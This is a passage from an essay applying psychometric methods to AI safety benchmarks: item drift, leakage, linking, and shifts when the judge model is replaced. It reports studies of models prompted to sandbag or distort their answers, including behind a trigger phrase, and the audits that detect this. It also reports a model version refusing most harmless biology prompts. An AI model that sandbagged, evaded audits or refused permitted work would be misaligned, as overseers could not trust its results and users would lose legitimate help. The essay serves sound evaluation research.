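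The deepest disagreement is about what a score is. In a *reflective* measure, the answers reflect an underlying trait, while in a *formative* one, the parts define the total. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, gives the example of alcohol consumption, which is the sum of the units people drink whether or not beer drinkers also drink wine. Welzel and colleagues treat values as formative. Meuleman and colleagues answer that Welzel's group hasn't justified this choice or dealt with its disadvantages for checking a questionnaire. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) repeat in their rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*, that standard tests can't distinguish the arithmetic artifact from a real difference in how people understand the questions.

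Robitzsch and Lüdtke joined the critics in 2023. According to Bratt, they argue that invariance tests cannot replace the non-statistical work of showing that measures are equivalent, though they consider the tests useful for understanding data quality. A comparison with drug trials supports part of their case. A trial can report an average effect even if some patients benefit more than others, and a benchmark can report an average over items that shift by different amounts. Methods that adjust for DIF are not automatically more accurate than that average, because each assumes something about which items shifted.

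Bratt's own evidence supports using simple averages to describe countries. He used survey answers about social and political trust from 546,954 people in 39 countries. Scalar invariance did not hold across countries, yet in each survey round the countries' simple averages correlated at 0.98 or higher with scores adjusted by the alignment method. The simple averages understated the uncertainty, however. In the latest round, their confidence intervals for social trust overlapped in 4.9% of cases, compared with 8.4% after adjustment. Bratt also warns that such a high correlation can hide a large discrepancy for one or two countries. In a comparison of AI models, a similar discrepancy could affect the top two models on a leaderboard.

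He also shows that measures can pass an invariance test without being equivalent. During the COVID-19 pandemic, nine of 31 countries replaced interviewers with questionnaires that people completed alone, which probably made people less inclined to give socially desirable answers. If such a change lowers scores on all the trust items together, the test won't detect it.

### Plain failure rates

A safety score is formative if it is meant only as the share of a defined set of requests that a model failed. It isn't meant to measure a trait, so DIF is not an error in the score. In the pest controller example, B did refuse more of the 100 requests than A when the biography was present. To compare the two rates, the tester needs the same requests, context, number of attempts and scoring rule for both models, and a judge whose errors don't favor either model. Chouldechova and colleagues set essentially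 these conditions.

The requests must also belong in the set. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "political activities" prompts from an earlier benchmark, which were supposed to violate OpenAI's usage policy. They found that complying would clearly violate the policy for one prompt, would be borderline for seven and would clearly be allowed for two. The failure rate on those ten prompts is well defined and easy to compare between models, but it doesn't measure how often they violate the policy.

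Invariance matters again when someone uses the rate to describe anything beyond those requests and that context. Calling A "less cautious" because it scored 66% implies it would also refuse fewer other requests, which is false for most of the benchmark. Even a claim about failure rates in general depends on the mix of requests. Poisons make up 20% of this set. If they made up less than about 12%, A would have the higher refusal rate with the biography present.

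For these 100 requests alone, with 50 answers to each, B's three-point lead has a standard error of 0.9 points. If the requests are a random sample from a larger population, the tester must also allow for differences between requests, for example by resampling whole requests along with their answers. The standard error then rises to 1.7 points, and B's lead is no longer statistically significant at the 5% level.

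## Tracking one model over versions

Between 1984 and 1986, reading scores in a national survey of American students appeared to fall steeply. The organizers had reused questions from 1984 but changed their order and surroundings, and Zwick (1992) reports that such changes explained part of the drop. According to Education Week (1990), the official report advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." A developer comparing a new model with its predecessor runs the same risk, because the items, the judge, the default system prompt and the tools may all have changed since the last release.

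*Item drift* is DIF over time, and an analyst can check for it by treating the model version as the group. As with other contexts, the data can't separate a shift in every item from a change in the trait, so analysts usually assume that most items are stable. *Estimating Trends With Differential Item Functioning* (Engels, Lüdtke and Robitzsch, 2026) calls drift balanced if the items' shifts add up to zero and unbalanced if they don't. Unbalanced drift is more dangerous because it can look like a change in the model.

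### What changes between releases

A published prompt can end up in a later model's training data. A model that has learned to refuse the exact wording of a benchmark request will pass that item without being more cautious about similar requests. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) studied 21 models and four common questionnaires, and found that models could recall the items and scoring rules and adjust their answers to reach a target score. A DIF test can find a few leaked items because their results shift relative to the rest. If the whole benchmark leaks, the results on every item may shift together, which would make the model look safer and could hide the leak from the test.

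Private items help show whether public ones have leaked. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, describe a reasoning benchmark with 615 public and 205 private problems. They estimate each model's trait separately from the two sets and plan to flag any model whose estimates differ by more than two standard errors. Their results suggest that this cutoff is too low. They tested 47 model configurations while all the problems were still private, so none could have leaked, yet the median gap between the two estimates was 0.13 logits. Judging by the standard errors for the whole benchmark, the cutoff would be about 0.12 logits and would flag roughly half of these configurations. The 95th percentile of the gaps, 0.45 logits, would be a safer cutoff.

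Saturation is a different problem, in which the items keep their difficulty but the model passes nearly all of them, so further changes are hard to detect. A rise from 98% to 99% is 0.7 logits, but on 400 items with one answer each, failures drop only from eight to four. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues found in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* that trait estimates can separate models whose raw safety scores cluster near the maximum. Trait estimates help only while the models still fail some items.

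A ceiling can also mislead people about what changed between versions. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 the same 141 prompts about biological research, five times each. The first two versions behaved almost identically. Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the harmless prompts, up from 32.9%. *RefusalBench* concludes that the model became more restrictive without getting better at detecting harmful requests. But the refusal rate on prompts with possible harmful uses was already 100%, so this test could not have shown an improvement.

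Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that its predecessor had usually answered, and there were no changes in the other direction. These prompts account for 112 changed answers out of a possible 115, so the model went from almost always answering them to almost always refusing, a shift of several logits on each prompt. Either a general rise in caution or a new rule about particular subjects could produce this pattern. To tell which, someone would have to compare the 23 prompts with those Opus 4.7 still answered.

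Refusals can become more or less common in newer versions of a model. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight releases and found substantially fewer default refusals in the newer GPT and Claude models, but more in the newer Qwen model.

An item can also change because of the software around the model. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), one model refused in all 15 runs to rate the reliability of a pseudo-scientific statement about human populations. The same version gave a rating of 25 every time when accessed through its API. Tools can have a similar effect. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) sent harmful requests to GPT-6-Luna alone and inside a research agent called DrugAgent. Explicit refusals fell from 46.0% to 8.7% with the agent, but the share of harmful requests that succeeded also fell slightly, from 2.7% to 1.3%. Adding the tools therefore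 makes the test about 2.2 logits harder if only an explicit refusal counts as a pass, but hardly changes the result if any harmless outcome counts.

| What changed | Can a DIF test separate it from a change in the model? | What the tester should do |
|---|---|---|
| A few items leaked | Yes, if most items are stable | Compare with private items |
| All the public items leaked | No, if they shift together | Compare with private items |
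| The model passes nearly everything | No | Add harder items before retiring old ones |
| The system prompt, tools or interface | Only the part that differs between items | Use the same setup for both versions |
| The judge | Only the part that differs between items | Rescore the old answers with the new judge |

### Replacing the judge

Suppose a model refused 80% of harmful requests last year, according to last year's judge, and its successor refuses 90% according to a new judge. The tester rescores last year's stored answers with the new judge and gets 84%. Four points of the apparent gain come from the change of judge, and the other six from differences between the two sets of answers. This comparison doesn't require access to the old judge, which may no longer be available. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, one of 12 judges became inaccessible partway through the study.

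That study also compared five pairs of older and newer judges. Switching judges changed the severity of the scores in every pair, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point essay scale. Without correction, the largest shift could have been mistaken for a decline in essay quality. Calibrating the judges on essays with human scores reduced this false decline to 0.1 points. Rescoring the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100.

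A shift in the average score is the easiest kind to correct. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had three pairs of older and newer judges score the same research proposals. They distinguish a change in the scale's origin, which calibration can fix, from a change in how the judge ranks the proposals, which requires rescoring. In a third failure, the judge stops distinguishing between proposals. The newer Mistral judge gave 93% of them the same score, although it wrote a different explanation for each. Rescoring with that judge would be useless, so Zhang and Yang recommend against using it. They propose a check of about 200 calls to identify the problem before anyone relies on a new judge.

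In their clearest change of origin, the newer Qwen judge was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations, but 37% of the proposals in the top 30% also changed. Some of that is noise between runs, but a tester who wants results for single items should still rescore all the stored answers instead of subtracting an average.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) adds a fixed set of human-labeled answers to those a judge model scores continuously. Changes in the product can't affect these answers, so if their scores move, the judge has changed. The method detected an unannounced change of judge model in all 60 simulated runs and never attributed the change to the product. Li also tested the common alternative of repeating an ordinary significance test after every new answer, which raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

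### Linking through common items

Suppose a tester calibrates a benchmark on last year's models and again on this year's, each time setting the average model's trait to 0. The two scales have different zeros. *Linking* puts them on one scale through anchor items that appear in both. *Linking of Rasch-Scaled Tests* gives the simplest formula:

v = (average anchor difficulty on the old scale) − (average anchor difficulty on the new scale)

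The tester adds v to every trait level and difficulty on the new scale to convert it to the old one. If ten anchors have an average difficulty of 0.3 on the old scale and −0.2 on the new one, v is 0.5. A model at 0.4 on the new scale is then at 0.9 on the old one.

Suppose one of the ten anchors leaks and becomes 2 logits easier. The new average falls by 0.2, to −0.4, v rises to 0.7, and the model appears to be at 1.1 instead of 0.9. For an item with a discrimination of 1 that the model should pass half the time, the predicted pass rate becomes 55%, which is 5 percentage points too high. The error is under 2 points for an item with a 90% pass rate. With 40 anchors, the same leak would shift the scale by only 0.05 logits.

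The direction of the drift also matters, because leaks that all make a model look safer would not cancel out. *Examining the joint impact of missing data mechanisms and item parameter drift* simulated tests in which 20% of the anchors drifted by 0.5 logits. The typical error in the constant rose by only about 18%, from 0.049 to 0.058, with almost no bias. If all those anchors had drifted the same way, a simple average would have been off by 0.1, about twice the original error. The small increase suggests that either the drifts largely canceled out or the linking method was robust to them.

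Using the median change in anchor difficulty instead of the average would remove the error caused by the single leaked item. Engels and colleagues compared several more elaborate methods in simulations. A method that shrinks small drifts to zero performed best, followed by linking methods that give outlying items less weight. Methods that assume no common item has changed performed worst when drift was unbalanced. One such method estimates the item parameters at the first time point and keeps them fixed at the second, as many AI benchmarks do when scoring new models.

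Testing the anchors before each link gives some protection. However, *Evaluating Different Equating Setups in the Continuous Item Pool Calibration* simulated repeated exams without drift and found that false alarms became more common as the samples grew. Errors also build up when a tester links many releases in a chain. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.1 logits, the standard error after nine links is 0.3 logits. Linking each release directly to the first avoids this, as long as the original anchors still work.

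### One version is one respondent

The responses of a new release aren't enough on their own to calibrate the items. On 400 items, the release produces 400 pass rates, but the simplest item response model has 401 unknowns, one difficulty per item plus the release's trait level. Repeating each item makes the pass rates more precise but doesn't reduce the number of unknowns. The responses also can't be used to estimate item discrimination, which requires respondents with different trait levels.

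The tester can still check whether one item changed more than the others between two versions of the same model. But as with any other context, the tester needs models from several developers, in both old and new versions, to show that the item has drifted for models in general.

One way around the shortage is to use item parameters estimated from other models. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) estimated them from 102 models, then scored between 61 and 94 checkpoints (copies saved during training) for each of six other models. Patel and colleagues tested this kind of scoring by leaving out each configuration in turn, and recovered its trait to within 0.063 logits. Their test used models from one period, so it couldn't reveal drift in later ones. Hofmann and colleagues warn that the parameters need regular updates. For example, all items that none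 of the original models passed get about the same maximum difficulty, so they can't show how much better a new model is.

Many checkpoints or development runs can also serve as the respondents. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied a data-analysis agent at Meta whose developers tested it 574 times in 52 days. They calibrated 519 questions on the first 287 runs. With 200 questions, their best method estimated the later runs' full pass rates with an average error of 1.03 percentage points. A simpler fixed set of 200 questions had an error of 1.40 points, or 1.41 when calibrated on only a single day's 14 runs. But predicting a total is easier than estimating single items. She and Lin suspect that runs of one agent contain too few distinct response patterns to estimate detailed item parameters. They recommend recalibrating after any major change to the model,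 prompts or tools, and running the full benchmark periodically.

The third option is to rerun a reference set of older models with every release. Suppose the new version's log odds of refusal are 0.8 higher than its predecessor's a year ago, but the log odds for ten reference models with unchanged weights have also risen by 0.3 since then. The 0.3 must come from changes in the judge or the test software, which leaves 0.5 for the new version, assuming those changes affected all the models equally. This method can't detect whether test items leaked into the new version's training data, because the reference models finished training before the items became public.

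*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) links capability benchmarks from 2024 to 2026 using models that were tested more than once. It treats a benchmark as a new item when scores change for more than half of the models tested both before and after, with a median change of at least one percentage point. The method assumes that each model version stays the same, which is safest to assume when the tester has stored the model's weights.

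The reference set also helps to introduce new items when the existing ones become too easy for the models. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) calibrates its anchors on a fixed panel of models and adds harder items to the same scale when needed.

### Auditing a single model

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, whose eight-benchmark study found about three factors, also developed three audits in August 2026 that need nothing from a model except its answers. Each audit requires more stored information than the last. The first uses item parameters, the second adds an earlier trait estimate, and the third adds the model's earlier answers.

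*Person-fit* statistics measure whether a pattern of answers is plausible for a model with a given trait level. If pᵢ is the predicted chance of passing item i and xᵢ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the log-likelihood of the pattern is

ℓ = Σ[xᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − xᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

The statistic l_z is ℓ minus its expected value, divided by its standard deviation. Suppose the predicted chances of refusing six requests are 95%, 90%, 80%, 20%, 10% and 5%. A model that refuses only the first three has an l_z of 0.8. A model that refuses only the second, third and sixth also refuses three requests, but its l_z is −3.0.

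Fonseca Rivera and colleagues prompted models to distort their results on 196 HarmBench items. This is often called sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, although here it raised the estimated refusal trait. They set the person-fit cutoff to flag 10% of 171 ordinary models and tested about 30 distorted runs of each kind.

| Where the model distorted its answers | Flagged by person-fit | Median change in trait |
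|---|---|---|
| In one category of harm | 90% | 0.24 to 0.35 logits |
| Only on items with a trigger phrase | 97% | 0.24 to 0.35 logits |
| On every item | 35% | 1.69 logits |

Person-fit misses most uniform distortion because the distorted model looks like a normal model with a different trait level. The second audit therefore estimates the trait again from 40 items and compares it with the model's earlier estimate. It flagged 84% of the runs with uniform distortion. Together, the two audits caught 94% to 97% of each kind of distortion.

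These rates are promising, but the samples were small. The 90% figure comes from 28 of 31 runs, with a 95% interval of about 75% to 97%. False positives are also a problem when distortion is rare. If one model in 100 distorts selected answers, and person-fit catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the rest, only about 8% of the flagged models will be distorting answers. Combining the audits can't lower the 10% rate, because everything person-fit flags stays flagged.

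The experiment tested only models that were prompted to distort their answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that models trained to do so may be harder to catch, and they did not test models trained to evade these audits. They also say future models will need a new calibration.

For a new release, a flag from either audit is not by itself evidence of deception. The trait is supposed to change between versions, so the 40-item comparison is most useful when a provider says the model has stayed the same. Leaked or misread items can also cause poor person fit. A flag is a reason to read the answers that were unlikely given the item parameters.

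The third audit is a *response fingerprint*, which compares a model's answers item by item with stored ones. It can detect when one model has been substituted for another, even if the two have similar trait levels. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected new answers from 16 hosted endpoints (the addresses through which software reaches a model) on 500 items each. They identified 13 of 14 distinct models. The answers from two endpoints matched each other more closely than either set matched that endpoint's earlier answers, so the two probably served the same model.

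One endpoint gave different results from two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items, compared with the 2.0% expected from resampling. The change would be much less striking if the expected figure were 25%, the median disagreement between repeated runs across endpoints on TruthfulQA, where small changes in wording can change the score. On Do-Not-Answer, the median was only 2.8%. Because ordinary variation differs this much, a tester should measure it on the same endpoint, with the same items and judge, before looking for a change.

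### A protocol for each release

1. Fix the wording of the items, the system prompt, the tools, the interface, the sampling settings and the number of attempts. If the new release has a different default system prompt, test both versions with the old prompt and then both with the new one.
2. Keep at least a quarter of the items private, and choose anchors from both the public and private sets. Run any new items alongside the old ones for two releases before using them to measure a trend, as the report on the American reading survey recommended.
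3. Rerun the previous version, if it is still available, and a reference set of stored models from several developers. Run one of them twice to measure ordinary variation.
4. Have the current judge rescore all the stored answers, including some with human labels. If the judge gives nearly every answer the same score, or disagrees with the human labels more often for one version, fix or replace it before going on.
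5. Test the anchors for drift, and compare public with private items. Then test each item's change between the two versions relative to the anchors. With 50 answers per item from each version, a shift of 2 logits from even odds has a standard error of about 0.5, just enough to pass a Bonferroni correction for 400 items.
6. Calculate person-fit separately for each trait, and read the answers to every flagged item before choosing a remedy.
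7. Publish the settings, the judge's version, the anchors' changes and the results for each item. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) provides a shared format and repository for this. Its data include answers to individual items, so other researchers can fit their own item response models.

The published result should separate the sources of a change. In the earlier example, refusals rose from 80% to 90%, and four points of the rise came from the new judge. Suppose that after rescoring, the previous version refused 84% of both the public and private requests, while the new version refuses 90% of the public requests and 87% of the private ones. The developer should report a gain of three points on private requests. The other three points appeared only on the public requests and may come from leaked items.
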